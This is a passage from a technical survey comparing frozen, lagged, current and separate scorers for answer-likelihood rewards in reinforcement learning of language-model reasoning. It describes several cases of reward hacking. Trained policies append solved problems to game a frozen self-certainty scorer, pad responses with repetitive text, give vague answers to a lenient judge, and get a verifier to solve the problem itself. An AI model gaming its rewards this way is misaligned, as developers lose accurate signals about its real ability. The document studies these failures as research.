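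Much of the improvement over the starting model seems to come from better formatting. F1 counts a format violation as zero, so dividing it by the share of valid outputs gives a rough score for valid answers alone. That score is 0.62 for the starting model and 0.59 for the final agent. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the starting model may have followed the format mainly on easier questions, but nothing in them suggests that the agent got better at using evidence.

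The outcome-only agent collapsed because a group contributes nothing to training once every response in it gets −2. This is much more likely with the groups of two responses used in *CIGPO* than with IGPO's groups of 16. At step 100, 90.5% of the agent's outputs broke the format. If failures were independent, every response would fail in 82% of groups of two, but in only 20% of groups of 16.

The reading rewards carry some information about success. Over all checkpoints, runs with a correct answer had an average total gain of 4.06, compared with 2.10 for runs with a wrong answer in a valid format. This is slightly better evidence than the similar finding for IGPO, because the frozen copy doesn't write the final answer, so a high score doesn't directly make a correct answer more likely. But easier questions could still produce both higher gains and more correct answers.

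The experiment can't support a preference for a frozen scorer because it didn't include a current-policy scorer for comparison. It also didn't test the step gains, the separate normalisation and the rising weight one at a time, and the reported results come from one run with one model on one dataset. Preliminary runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model were unstable with and without step gains. The paper suggests that a simpler intermediate reward might have worked just as well, as long as it varied between responses.

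### Longer searches with TRACE

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran larger experiments in *TRACE*, with agents that can make up to 60 tool calls before answering. After each call, a frozen copy of the starting policy scores the reference answer. Tao and colleagues chose a frozen copy to keep the scores stable and to prevent the scorer from becoming another learned reward model.

TRACE changes the formula for the gain. Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the log-probability per token of the reference answer after $k$ tool calls. The change in value from one call is

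$$\delta_k = \log \frac{-\bar\ell_k + \epsilon}{-\bar\ell_{k+1} + \epsilon}$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$ in training. The reward depends on how much of the remaining gap a call closes. Moving from −5.1 to −5.0 earns 0.02, while moving from −0.2 to −0.1 earns 0.41, although the plain gain is 0.1 in both cases. Each call's reward then averages its own change with those of the next two calls, so that a search gets some credit for the useful page the agent opens afterwards.

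This formula could increase the reward for repeating an answer. Suppose reading a page raises the answer's log-probability per token from −3.0 to −0.5, and in the next turn the agent merely writes the answer in its notes, which raises it to −0.01. The plain gains are 2.50 and 0.49. TRACE's formula changes them to 1.64 and 1.70, so before the averaging across calls, writing the answer down gets a slightly larger reward than finding it.

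On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed document collection, TRACE raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 7.2% to 35.6%, compared with 30.0% for GRPO. With a 30-billion-parameter model, TRACE scored 42.6% and GRPO scored 36.4%. For both models, TRACE also beat GRPO on three benchmarks that use the open web.

In a separate comparison with the smaller model, plain differences in log-probability raised accuracy from 30.0% to 32.4%, and the gap formula raised it to 35.5%, so the plain differences account for less than half of the improvement. As the weight on the turn rewards increased, accuracy peaked at 35.6% and then fell to 34.5% and 31.1%. Tao and colleagues suggest that a large weight lets the frozen copy's estimate of progress dominate the reward for a correct answer. Each figure comes from a single run, and the baseline is again a policy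 with no step rewards, not one that scores itself.

### EDIT's frozen grading probe

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue most directly in *EDIT* that freezing prevents gaming. They train a model to mark students' exam answers by applying the mark scheme step by step, with the examiner's mark as the reference answer.

After each step, the training code inserts the text that normally introduces the final mark and reads the scorer's probability for every possible mark. It then computes the expected mark $\hat m_k$. If $m^*$ is the examiner's mark, $M$ the maximum mark and $T$ the number of steps, the extra reward is

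$$r_{\text{shape}} = -\frac{1}{M\,T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\ |\hat m_k - m^*| - \beta\big)$$

The tolerance $\beta$ allows small errors. For example, suppose a question is worth 4 marks, the correct mark is 3, the tolerance is 0.75, and the expected marks after three steps are 3.2, 1.5 and 2.8. Only the middle value is outside the tolerance, by 0.75, so the penalty is 0.75 / 12, or about 0.06. The penalty has a weight of 0.3 or less, and the main reward depends on how close the final mark is to the examiner's. Unlike a step gain, this penalty doesn't give a larger reward for a larger jump. A step that states the right mark can at most bring the penalty to zero for the steps that follow.

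The scorer is a frozen copy of the model, saved after supervised training on corrected examples of marking and before reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues give two reasons for freezing it. The first is that a policy that scored itself could reduce the penalty by shifting its readout, the probabilities it gives to the marks, without marking more faithfully. The second is that the supervised model is already a competent marker, so its expectations are a reasonable guide.

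GRPO doesn't differentiate through the penalty, so even without freezing, nothing pushes the readout directly towards the right mark. The readout could drift only through the weights it shares with the written reasoning, and freezing prevents this drift.

Wu and colleagues then checked whether the frozen copy still closely matched the trained policy. They compared the two models' mark probabilities at every step of 200 marked answers from a biology test set and found a mean KL divergence of 0.026. A policy trained from the same start without the penalty had drifted further, to 0.064, and the difference grew towards the end of its reasoning.

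This is good evidence that the scorer had not become outdated, but much weaker evidence that freezing it stopped any gaming. If the policy and the frozen copy give almost the same probabilities, scoring these responses with the policy itself would have produced almost the same penalties. A policy that scored itself throughout training might have drifted further, but Wu and colleagues didn't train one.

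The penalty itself helped slightly. Over three pairs of runs on biology questions not used in training, it raised agreement with the examiners by 0.021, to 0.580 (1 is perfect agreement). On a set of history questions, agreement rose by 0.012, with a confidence interval that included zero.

### When the copy becomes outdated

As the policy changes, a frozen copy's score can diverge from the policy's own success rate, which the argument for self-scoring relies on.

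Style is one cause. Suppose the policy learns to solve a type of equation in two terse lines, after which it answers correctly 90% of the time. The starting model can't follow the shorthand and gives the reference answer a probability of only 0.2. With a longer version that spells out every step, both models give the reference answer a probability of 0.85. The frozen scorer therefore scores the longer version 1.45 nats higher, although the policy does slightly better with the short one. That preference may suit a developer who wants reasoning that another model can follow, but it works against one who wants accurate answers in fewer tokens.

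The frozen copy's ability also matters, because a step can earn a gain only if the copy can use it. In *EDIT*, when Wu and colleagues skipped the supervised stage and used their penalty on the original Qwen3-8B model, agreement with examiners on new biology questions was 0.518, below the 0.535 from training without the penalty. After the supervised stage, the penalty raised agreement from 0.560 to 0.575. These are single runs, and skipping the supervised stage changed the policy as well as the scorer, so the results only suggest that a weak scorer caused the drop.

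In the most useful test of staleness, Tao and colleagues replaced the starting model as scorer with a checkpoint from step 200, and accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus went from 35.6% to 36.1%. The half-point difference between single runs is too small to interpret. The starting model was a good enough scorer, at least in that setting.

However, the conditions in both TRACE and EDIT favoured a frozen scorer. Training lasted a few hundred updates, and the scorer had to predict a short answer or a single mark. EDIT also penalized the policy for moving away from its starting point. Much longer training could leave a frozen copy further behind the policy. *NOVER* argues against frozen scorers and uses a lagged copy instead.

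The problem disappears if the frozen copy is the model that will use the reasoning. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) train a policy to plan the next chapter of a book. A frozen copy of the policy from the start of training writes the chapter from that plan. The copy also scores the plan by how much it lowers the perplexity of the real next chapter. The copy's likelihoods remain relevant however much the policy changes, because the policy never writes the chapter.

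Their method, VR-CLI, also caps the reward for a plan. A plan that reduces perplexity by less than 0.05% gets no reward, and one that reduces it by 2% or more gets the full reward of 1, so giving away more of the chapter beyond that point doesn't increase the reward. When people who work in creative writing compared chapters, the estimated chance that they preferred the trained planner's was 76.5% against chapters without a plan and 64.7% against chapters from an untrained planner, with only 20 pairs in each comparison. The reduction in perplexity had a correlation of 0.33 with these judgements, so it was a real but weak guide to quality.

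### Searching a fixed scorer for weaknesses

Every scorer overrates some text. When the current policy does the scoring, later updates may strengthen or correct these errors. A frozen copy's errors stay the same throughout training, so the policy has thousands of updates in which it can learn to produce the overrated text.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, compared fixed and current scorers. Their method, Intuitor, uses no reference answer. It rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the scorer's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the whole response. The fixed starting model computed this reward in one run, and the current policy computed it in the other. Both runs used 224 responses per update.

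After about 100 updates, the policy with the fixed scorer began to exploit it by appending another problem, already solved, to its answer. Response length jumped and accuracy on validation questions collapsed. The run with the current scorer stayed stable.

Freezing the scorer stops it from changing, but the policy can still write text that the scorer overrates. In Intuitor's case, that was enough to ruin the policy. This result only seems to contradict *EDIT*, where the frozen scorer was supposed to prevent gaming.

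This particular trick wouldn't work with an answer-likelihood reward. Adding an easy, solved problem raises the response's average certainty because it adds many confident tokens, but it shouldn't make the reference answer to a different problem more likely. Intuitor's comparison shows that a frozen copy of the policy can fail quickly where the current policy doesn't, but it doesn't prove that current scorers are safe. Zhao, Kang and colleagues found that training collapsed when they differentiated through self-certainty directly, and *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* documents current scorers that reinforced wrong answers.

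A related failure appears in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). Yoon, Seo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. They then added a small bonus for responses to which a frozen copy of the model assigned high probability, given the request without its constraints. The frozen copy scores the response itself, so there is again no reference answer.

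The average log-likelihood per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while a judge model's rating of the responses fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became highly repetitive, because repeated text is easy to predict. The bonus was 0.1 times the exponential of the log-likelihood, so the rise added only about 0.03 to the reward, compared with up to 1 from the checker. Training on the checker alone also lowered the rating, to 2.16, but by making responses very short, so the bonus didn't cause all of the decline. Adding the bonus made responses repetitive instead of very short.

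Their remedy was to stop rewarding likelihood above a normal level. A response gets the bonus only if its likelihood lies between those of two responses from the starting model, one written with the constraints and one without. A response above the upper limit loses its whole reward. The rating was 4.01 with both limits and 3.51 without the upper one. This rule doesn't suit step gains exactly, because good reasoning should make the reference answer very likely by the end. VR-CLI's cap is milder, since it withholds extra reward without imposing a penalty.

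Experiments outside language models help show when a frozen scorer is enough. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) used four small grid-based games and three simulated robots, each with a way to collect reward without doing the intended task. As a baseline for their own method, they trained a model to predict rewards from data in which the exploit was absent or very unlikely. They then froze that model and continued training the policy on its predictions. If the model had kept learning, it would have learned to predict the exploit's reward as well.

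In five of the seven tasks, training on the frozen reward model worked as well as training on the true reward. It failed badly in a game where the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell. A supervisor was always present in the reward model's training data, but only half the time in the full game. The frozen model's predictions became inaccurate after this change, and nine of the ten policies trained on them did worse than the worst policy trained on the true reward.

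It also failed in a game about watering tomatoes, where a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. The observed reward rose far above what real watering could earn, while true performance fell. Even in one of the five successes, a task with a four-legged robot, one of the ten policies exploited errors in the frozen model. Its predicted reward rose above what was achievable while its true performance collapsed, but the average over the ten runs largely hid this.

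The five successes don't carry over directly, because these reward models were small networks trained to predict reward, whereas a frozen language model was never trained to judge reasoning. The failures are more relevant because they happened when the policy reached situations that the frozen reward model's training data didn't cover. A policy that trains for long enough on an answer-likelihood reward may similarly start to write text unlike anything its frozen copy would produce.

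Replacing the frozen copy from time to time would limit how long the model can exploit any one weakness. Zhao, Kang and colleagues suggest either updating the copy periodically or mixing fixed and current scoring. *Dr. Free* (2026) replaces its frozen scorer at the start of each training round with the model from the previous round.

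## Scoring with a lagged copy

A lagged copy follows the policy with a delay, so lasting improvements reach the scorer but brief fluctuations mostly don't. Training code usually updates such a copy in one of two ways. Periodic copying overwrites the scorer's weights with the policy's every so many updates and leaves them fixed in between. Weight averaging mixes part of the policy into the scorer each time:

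$$\phi \leftarrow d\,\phi + (1-d)\,\theta$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the scorer's weights, $\theta$ for the policy's, and $d$ for the share of the old scorer that the update keeps.

In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) trace periodic copying to 2015 work on game-playing networks, which learned from targets computed by an older copy called the target network. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of update on the reference model that keeps a language model near its starting point during preference training.

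### Reasoning perplexity

In *NOVER*, Liu, Qi and colleagues use a lagged copy to compute answer likelihoods. They turn each likelihood into what they call reasoning perplexity:

$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{\log p(a \mid q, z)}{L \cdot N}\right), \qquad N = \max(1,\ 1 + \log |z|)$$

$L$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $|z|$ is the number in the reasoning. A lower reasoning perplexity is better. For a question about how the body gets rid of cholesterol, the better of two responses had a reasoning perplexity of 1.406 and the worse one had 1.516.

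The factor $N$ is meant to correct for the length of the reasoning, but it favors longer reasoning. Suppose two responses both give the reference answer a log-probability of −1 per token. With 100 tokens of reasoning the perplexity is 1.195, and with 1,000 tokens it is 1.135. The longer response scores better although the answer is no more likely. It would keep that advantage until the answer's log-probability fell to −1.41 per token.

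The perplexities varied so widely between responses that training was unstable, so Liu and colleagues reward only the ranking within each group of eight. On questions with an objective answer, the response with the lowest perplexity gets 1 and the others get 0. On open-ended tasks, the reward falls evenly from 1 for the best response to 1/8 for the worst. Drift that leaves the order unchanged therefore has no effect on the reward. But on an objective question, a tiny drift that swaps the top two responses moves the whole reward from one to the other.

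A second reward, for efficiency, is the share of the other responses in the group that have both higher perplexity and longer reasoning. A third rewards correct formatting. The first two count only if the format is correct, and all three have equal weight.

NOVER scores only complete reasoning. A lagged copy could also measure the gain from each step, but the same version of the copy would have to score the reasoning before and after the step. Otherwise, the change between versions would be counted as progress by the policy.

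### How far the scorer lags

NOVER updates its scorer every 100 steps and keeps 0.9 of the old weights. After $k$ updates, the starting weights make up $0.9^k$ of the scorer. That share halves after log 0.5 / log 0.9 ≈ 6.6 updates, or about 660 training steps.

| Training steps | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights' share of the scorer | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

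Training can run for up to 5,000 steps, but most runs end earlier, when the reward on validation questions no longer improves. After 1,000 steps, the starting model still makes up about a third of the mixture of weights in NOVER's scorer, so in short runs the scorer behaves much like a frozen copy. In a long run, if the policy changes at a steady pace, the scorer settles at 900 to 1,000 steps behind it. These figures describe the scorer's weights, and its behaviour need not change in proportion.

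They also depend on which model the 0.9 applies to. Both the paper and the *NOVER* project page apply it to the old scorer. Gorbatovski and colleagues, whose method NOVER follows, instead define the coefficient as the policy's share. The software library that NOVER builds on does the same, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. If NOVER's training code passed 0.9 to the library's own setting, the starting weights' share would fall to 0.1% after 300 steps, and the method would in effect copy the policy every 100 steps.

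The lagged copy takes up little extra memory. NOVER trains only a small set of added weights, about 0.4% of the model's parameters, so the policy and the scorer can share the rest.

### What stabilised NOVER

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the method by tracking response length during training:

| Rewards | Scorer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format and reasoning | Never synchronised | In one run, overlong and garbled text with a broken format |
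| Format and reasoning | Never synchronised | In another, almost no reasoning, such as one keyword naming the subject |
| Format and reasoning | Synchronised | Much less trouble, but length still sometimes exploded in the end |
| Efficiency reward and format condition added | Probably never synchronised | Repeated breakdowns and partial recoveries |
| Efficiency reward and format condition added | Synchronised | Stable |

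The paper doesn't state directly how the fourth run handled synchronisation, but nothing else separates that run from the full method. If synchronisation was the difference, neither it nor the reward changes were enough alone. The format condition helps a broken run recover by giving garbled responses no reward, which leaves an incentive to produce readable ones again.

A scorer that never synchronises is a frozen copy, so the first two runs are evidence against freezing. Liu and colleagues blame both failures on a scorer that no longer matched the policy. The length factor in reasoning perplexity could also explain the explosion, because it rewards longer reasoning whichever copy does the scoring, although the efficiency reward favours shorter reasoning. However, the length factor can't explain why other runs collapsed to a keyword, and synchronisation did reduce the explosions.

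The ablation added the efficiency reward and the format condition together, so it can't separate their effects. It also didn't vary NOVER's KL penalty. No run used the current policy as the scorer, so the experiment compares a lagged scorer with a frozen one but not with one that updates immediately. A stable response length is weak evidence of sound reasoning, since a policy could write 150 tokens every time and still reveal the answer in the first ten.

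The efficiency reward may even encourage the policy to state the answer early, since few texts make the reference answer as likely in as few tokens as a plain statement of it. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the policy's reasoning and found that the share that stated facts or conclusions without working them out rose noticeably during training. They describe this as skipping redundant steps. The policy could also be stating the answer early, and the classification doesn't distinguish the two.

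NOVER also reports stable training for more than 200,000 steps, forty times the limit in its main settings. By then the scorer retains essentially none of the starting weights, so it can't have kept training stable by tying the policy to the starting model.

### NOVER against judges and trained verifiers

On seven tasks ranging from general reasoning to story writing and translation, NOVER raised the average accuracy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model from 31.1% to 47.3%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached 38.9%. The publicly released instruction-tuned version scored 46.4% without this training, so the practical gain over it is small. The *NOVER* project page reports gains on all three general reasoning sets for Llama-3.1-8B, but a drop from 33.0% to 32.2% on one of the three for Mistral-7B.

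NOVER scored 23.4%, against 29.7% for fine-tuning, on questions about what someone knows after missing the relevant part of a conversation. The correct answer is that the person doesn't know. The fine-tuned model learned this pattern from the reference answers, but NOVER reinforces only what the policy writes, and the policy seldom wrote such an answer. Training only on the policy's own outputs should also make NOVER less prone to memorising reference answers than methods that train on them directly.

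The comparison with other ways of checking answers used WebInstruct, a set of general questions. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.3 | 33.5 |
| Reward from a trained verifier | 18.3 | 30.0 |
| Reward from a judge model, lenient prompt | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| Reward from a judge model, strict prompt | Training failed | 21.6 |
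| NOVER | 28.1 | 36.6 |

The policies learned to exploit the two models that read their answers. With the lenient judge, they gave vague answers that contained nothing clearly wrong. With the trained verifier, a policy might write only the first steps and prompt the verifier to finish the calculation. The verifier then solved the problem itself and passed the response. The strict judge approved so few responses that the policy had little to learn from.

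These tricks don't work on an answer-likelihood scorer because it doesn't judge whether the policy's answer is right. A vague answer gets no reward unless the reasoning before it makes the reference answer likely. The experiment supports likelihood scoring over these judges, but it isn't evidence for or against using a lagged copy to compute the likelihood.

### The athlete and the referee

Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that a model that scores itself is "both athlete and referee". They reply that the scorer doesn't judge anything, because the reference answer is external and objective.

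The reference answer determines which answer counts, but the credit each piece of reasoning gets also depends on the scorer's weights. Suppose one response raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.6 and another raises it to 0.7. A different scorer with the same reference answer might reverse their order, and NOVER's ranking would then give the whole reward to the first response.

The ablation also counts against the argument, because the runs that ended in garbled text or a single keyword had the same external reference answers as the stable run. An objective answer therefore didn't keep the scores reliable by itself, even when the scorer was a fixed model.

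### Frozen, lagged and current teachers

NOVER does not directly compare several delays, but researchers have done so in on-policy self-distillation. In this method, the model being trained, called the student, writes a response to a problem. A copy of the model, called the teacher, receives the response along with extra information, such as the correct solution, and computes its own next-token probabilities at each position in the response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher, like a scorer, can be frozen, lagged or current.

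Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B with each kind of teacher for up to 200 steps. Before training, the model averaged 19.5% on four sets of competition mathematics problems. These are the best averages each run reached:

| Teacher | Accuracy (%) | Reached at step |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 41.0 | 50 |
| Copied every 30 steps | 60.0 | 200 |
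| Copied every 20 steps | 63.3 | 200 |
| Copied every 10 steps | 63.5 | 100 |
| Averaged, keeping 0.7 of the old teacher | 65.0 | 100 |
| Averaged, keeping 0.5 | 64.5 | 100 |
| Averaged, keeping 0.3 | 65.4 | 150 |
| Current | 66.0 | 100 |

Every refreshed teacher beat the frozen one by at least 19 points. The differences among most of the refreshed teachers are too small to interpret, since each schedule had one run and the table shows that run's best checkpoint.

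Yin and colleagues also found a likely reason for the gap. At the end of wrong solutions, the frozen teacher gave a probability of 94.5% to stopping there, even though it had seen the correct solution. At points where a response had gone on to reconsider, it gave only 22.0% to the word that began the reconsideration, such as "Wait". The frozen teacher therefore kept giving high probability to an early stop while the student was learning to check its work. When the teacher moved with the student, its probability of stopping on the same fixed texts fell from 90.4% to 41.3%, and its probability of reconsidering rose from 32.8% to 77.4%. This change is scorer drift as defined here, and it accompanied a large real improvement.

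None of these teachers lagged nearly as far as NOVER's scorer. If an averaged teacher keeps 70% of its weights at each step, the starting model's share falls to half in two steps. NOVER's scorer takes 660 steps to reach that point, and after 200 steps it would still be 81% starting model. The results for these teachers show that a short lag did about as well as none, but they don't cover a long one.

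Current teachers can also fail. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the full method's accuracy peaked at 26.9% at step 50 and had fallen to 1.5% by step 200, when responses averaged 32,005 tokens, about the maximum allowed. Yin and colleagues didn't try lagged teachers at this size.

### Results that disagree

Guo and colleagues got almost the opposite ordering when they trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions. With a teacher copied at every step, responses reached 16,908 tokens by step 14, and the run had to stop. Copying every second step ended at 22.5% accuracy. After 100 steps, a frozen teacher scored 69.7%, which beat every copying interval they tried from 3 to 20 steps. Copying every 50 steps did best at 75.5%, and an averaged teacher that kept a 0.96 share of its previous weights at each step scored 71.3%.

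Over 300 steps, the run that copied the student into the teacher every 50 steps collapsed at step 189 and ended with zero accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest that a scheduled copy can happen when the student is doing badly, which passes its errors to the teacher all at once. The averaged teacher avoided a sudden collapse and again reached 71.3%, though the student's output grew steadily more random.

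Smaller comparisons also conflict. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a frozen teacher was stable but weaker, training with the current student as teacher diverged, and an averaged teacher did best. An averaged teacher also gave the best final reward in *VISD* (2026), a paper on video reasoning. But *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports better mathematics results with a frozen teacher than with one moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step. With the moving teacher, the student learned to express less doubt, the updates passed this change to the teacher, and the next student expressed even less. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review published a month before Yin and colleagues' comparison, listed the choice of teacher update as an open question.

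The experiments differ in their objectives as well as their schedules. Guo and colleagues measured the gap between student and teacher with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure. When Yin and colleagues used it instead of their usual measure, accuracy ended at 18.0%, slightly below that of the untrained model. A schedule that works with one objective may therefore fail with another.

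### Why a teacher is not a scorer

In distillation, the student learns to imitate the teacher's target for every token. A frozen teacher therefore limits what the student can learn, and a moving teacher passes its flaws straight back to the student. An answer-likelihood scorer only scores text that the policy has already written, so the policy can keep improving its reasoning under a frozen scorer as long as better reasoning still gets a higher score. Group normalisation also removes any score drift that affects all responses equally, and distillation has no equivalent step.

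The only direct test of an outdated scorer is consistent with this. Using a newer scorer changed TRACE's accuracy by only half a point, whereas Yin and colleagues found a 25-point gap between a frozen and a current teacher in distillation. The distillation results are therefore a poor guide to how much a frozen scorer would reduce accuracy. They are more useful as a warning that a copy that closely follows the policy can amplify its habits.

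### What a lag does to feedback

Training on a phrase that the scorer overrates can make the policy overrate it more. If the current policy is the scorer, that change affects the next batch. A lagged copy picks up the change gradually, which filters out short-lived habits but not lasting ones. Under NOVER's rule, a tenth of a lasting change reaches the scorer at the next synchronisation, about two thirds within 1,000 steps and nearly all within 5,000. If the policy drops the phrase after 100 steps, at most a tenth of the change reaches the scorer, and that fades.

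A rough model shows what this does to a habit that feeds on itself. Let $x$ be the strength of the habit in the policy and $y$ the amount by which the scorer overrates it:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = c\,y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{x - y}{\tau}$$

Here $c$ is how quickly the reward reinforces the habit, and $\tau$ is the delay, about 950 steps for NOVER. Without a delay, $y$ equals $x$ and the habit grows at the rate $c$. With a delay, it eventually grows at a rate $\lambda$ satisfying $\lambda(1 + \lambda\tau) = c$, so $\lambda$ is smaller than $c$ but always above zero. If $c$ is 0.01, the habit doubles every 69 steps with a current scorer and about every 250 steps with NOVER's lagged scorer.

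Now suppose that something else, such as a KL penalty or a reward for correct answers, weakens the habit at a rate $b$. In this model, the habit dies out if $b$ is larger than $c$ and grows if it is smaller. The lag affects how fast the habit grows, but not whether it grows. Only a frozen copy breaks the loop completely, but it gives the policy a fixed target to exploit.

A slower loop is still useful because it gives a developer time to notice the problem. Periodic updates also make drift easy to measure. Drift happens only at a synchronisation, so a developer can measure it by scoring the same stored responses just before and just after one.

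The developer can also make each update depend on evidence of progress. Guo and colleagues refresh their teacher only if enough steps have passed, the average reward has improved since the last refresh, and the longest responses aren't growing out of proportion. Their run refreshed the teacher three times in 300 steps and ended at 80.6%, the best result in their comparison. With an answer-likelihood reward, though, the average reward is a score that drift and early answers can inflate. Accuracy on questions outside the training set would be a safer trigger.

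## Scoring with a separate model

Frozen and lagged copies are built from the policy's own weights, so they inherit its errors in interpreting text and its phrasing preferences. A separate scorer, such as a Llama model scoring a Qwen policy, doesn't inherit those errors, and updating the policy doesn't change it. It can also be more capable than the policy, and so correctly score useful steps that the policy would misinterpret.

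A separate model always takes extra memory, however, while a frozen copy of the policy is often already loaded for the KL penalty. At 16 bits per weight, the weights take up about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 gigabytes for one with 70 billion. The separate model may also split text into different tokens and expect different markers between turns, so the training code has to convert each response before scoring it. It may reward text that makes the answer more likely under its own predictions but doesn't help the policy. It also has its own weaknesses, which the policy can learn to exploit.

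### When the scorer already knows the answer

A stronger scorer can be less informative, for the same reason that a memorised answer leaves little step gain: the gains for a response can't add up to more than $-\log p(a \mid q)$. Here is an invented case in which three scorers read the same useful step:

| Scorer | Question only | After the step | Step gain | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
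| Too weak to use the step | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.10 | 6.91 |
| About as able as the policy | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 3.00 |
| Able to answer unaided | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A change in wording could easily move the strong scorer's probability as much as the useful step did, and group normalisation would then magnify this noise along with the signal. *BOW* proves that in the limiting case, where an ideal scorer sees the question, the reasoning gets no training signal.

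Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, found the same problem with a related reward. They score a step by how much it changes the rate at which a second model, the prover, reaches the correct answer. They measure this rate from the prover's actual continuations, not from the likelihood of a reference answer. If the policy merely restates the question, a very strong prover succeeds equally often before and after, so the step gets no reward. But the prover also succeeds after a bad step, so that step gets no reward either. A very weak prover fails after good and bad steps alike, so neither gets a reward.

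Some of their provers are the policy with $K$ attempts, from which a reward model picks the best. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 5% to 15%. With perfect selection, the prover's chance rises by 10 points when $K$ is 1, by 29 points when $K$ is 4, and by only 0.6 points when $K$ is 100. Provers with a moderate $K$ above 1 also helped most in their experiments. A good prover separates the policy's better steps from its worse ones and broadly agrees with the policy about which steps are better. A model weaker than the policy can do this.

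Setlur and colleagues also argue against using the policy as its own prover. Standard policy-gradient training already credits each step with its effect on the policy's success rate, so adding the same quantity again pushes in the same direction as the outcome reward alone. This argument depends on true success rates, and the likelihood of a forced answer can be far from them, so it doesn't show that IGPO's gains are redundant.

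### The teacher in TIPS

*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026; presented at ICLR) rewards each turn of a search agent by how much it raises the likelihood of a correct answer under a "teacher model". In the main experiments, the teacher is a copy of the policy, refreshed about every 200 updates, so the scorer is a lagged version of the policy rather than a separate model.

Let $S_k$ be the text up to the end of turn $k$, and $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(M)}$ the acceptable answers. The teacher's score and the reward for the turn are

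$$\Phi(S_k) = \log \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{\text{teach}}(a^{(m)} \mid S_k), \qquad \Delta_k = \alpha\,[\Phi(S_k) - \Phi(S_{k-1})]$$

The sum counts "Tolstoy" and "Leo Tolstoy" together. Their pseudocode averages the log-probabilities of the answers instead, which would lower the score whenever one acceptable form is unlikely. They choose $\alpha$ so that a turn typically earns about 0.2, compared with 1 for a correct final answer.

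TIPS trains with PPO, which uses a second network's prediction of the expected reward as the baseline, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean reward. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, outcome-only PPO scored 37.3 in exact match and 45.1 in F1, while TIPS scored 41.7 and 51.2, relative gains of 11.8% and 13.6%. Most of the improvement came from three sets of multi-step questions, where exact match rose by 8 to 10 points. The other four sets gained less than 1.5 points each. Some of TIPS's lead comes from instability in outcome-only PPO, whose accuracy on multi-step questions fell during training and only partly recovered. Across five models, the relative gain in exact match ranged from 7.3% to 34.0%.

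Other turn rewards did worse in the same setup. Rewarding valid tool calls gave an exact match score of 29.5, well below PPO with no turn reward. Rewarding only turns that raised the teacher's score to a new high gave 35.2, probably because this ignores misleading turns. The size of the reward also mattered. When it averaged above 0.3 per turn, the change from PPO ranged from −3.4% to +3.1%, and when it averaged below 0.05, it had almost no effect on accuracy.

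Xie and colleagues also varied the refresh interval on two models. Refreshing every 200 updates worked best, with 100 and 250 close behind. A teacher that stayed fixed for all 500 updates did worse but still beat PPO. They also tried refreshing after every update, which means scoring with the current policy, but their claim that every TIPS run beat PPO covers only intervals of 100 to 500 updates. They say very frequent refreshes make the rewards noisy. These results favour a moderate lag more clearly than TRACE's half-point difference did, though the comparisons are small and cover one kind of task.

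### Teachers from other models

One ablation does use separate scorers. Xie and colleagues kept the policy, data and training settings the same and changed only the teacher. These are exact-match scores, with the PPO figure for Qwen3-4B worked out from the reported percentage gains:

| Policy | PPO, no teacher | Copy of the policy | Qwen3-4B already trained with TIPS | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
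| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 41.7 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.1 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 43.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter policy did worse with either separate teacher than with none. The trained Qwen3-4B was a poor teacher even though it was a better search agent than this policy ever became. Xie and colleagues conclude that a teacher's similarity to the policy matters more than its strength.

The separate teachers must have given misleading rewards or made training unstable to cause such a large drop in accuracy, because shaping too weak to matter left accuracy at PPO's level. Keeping the teacher fixed doesn't explain the drop by itself, since a fixed copy of the policy beat PPO. The settings could also have contributed, because a value of $\alpha$ that suits one teacher may be wrong for another whose log-likelihoods change more. The table gives only one figure per combination, with no spread across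 repeated runs.

The trained Qwen3-4B in the second row is a finished version of the policy, yet using it as the scorer produced a much smaller gain than using the lagged copy. This may be because it already assigns high likelihoods to too many of the answers given the question alone, but Xie and colleagues didn't measure those likelihoods.

The extra computation is a smaller obstacle. Scoring with a teacher the same size as the policy added about 12% to the computation in a training step and 16% to 18% to the step's running time. At that rate, a scorer ten times as large would more than double the computation.

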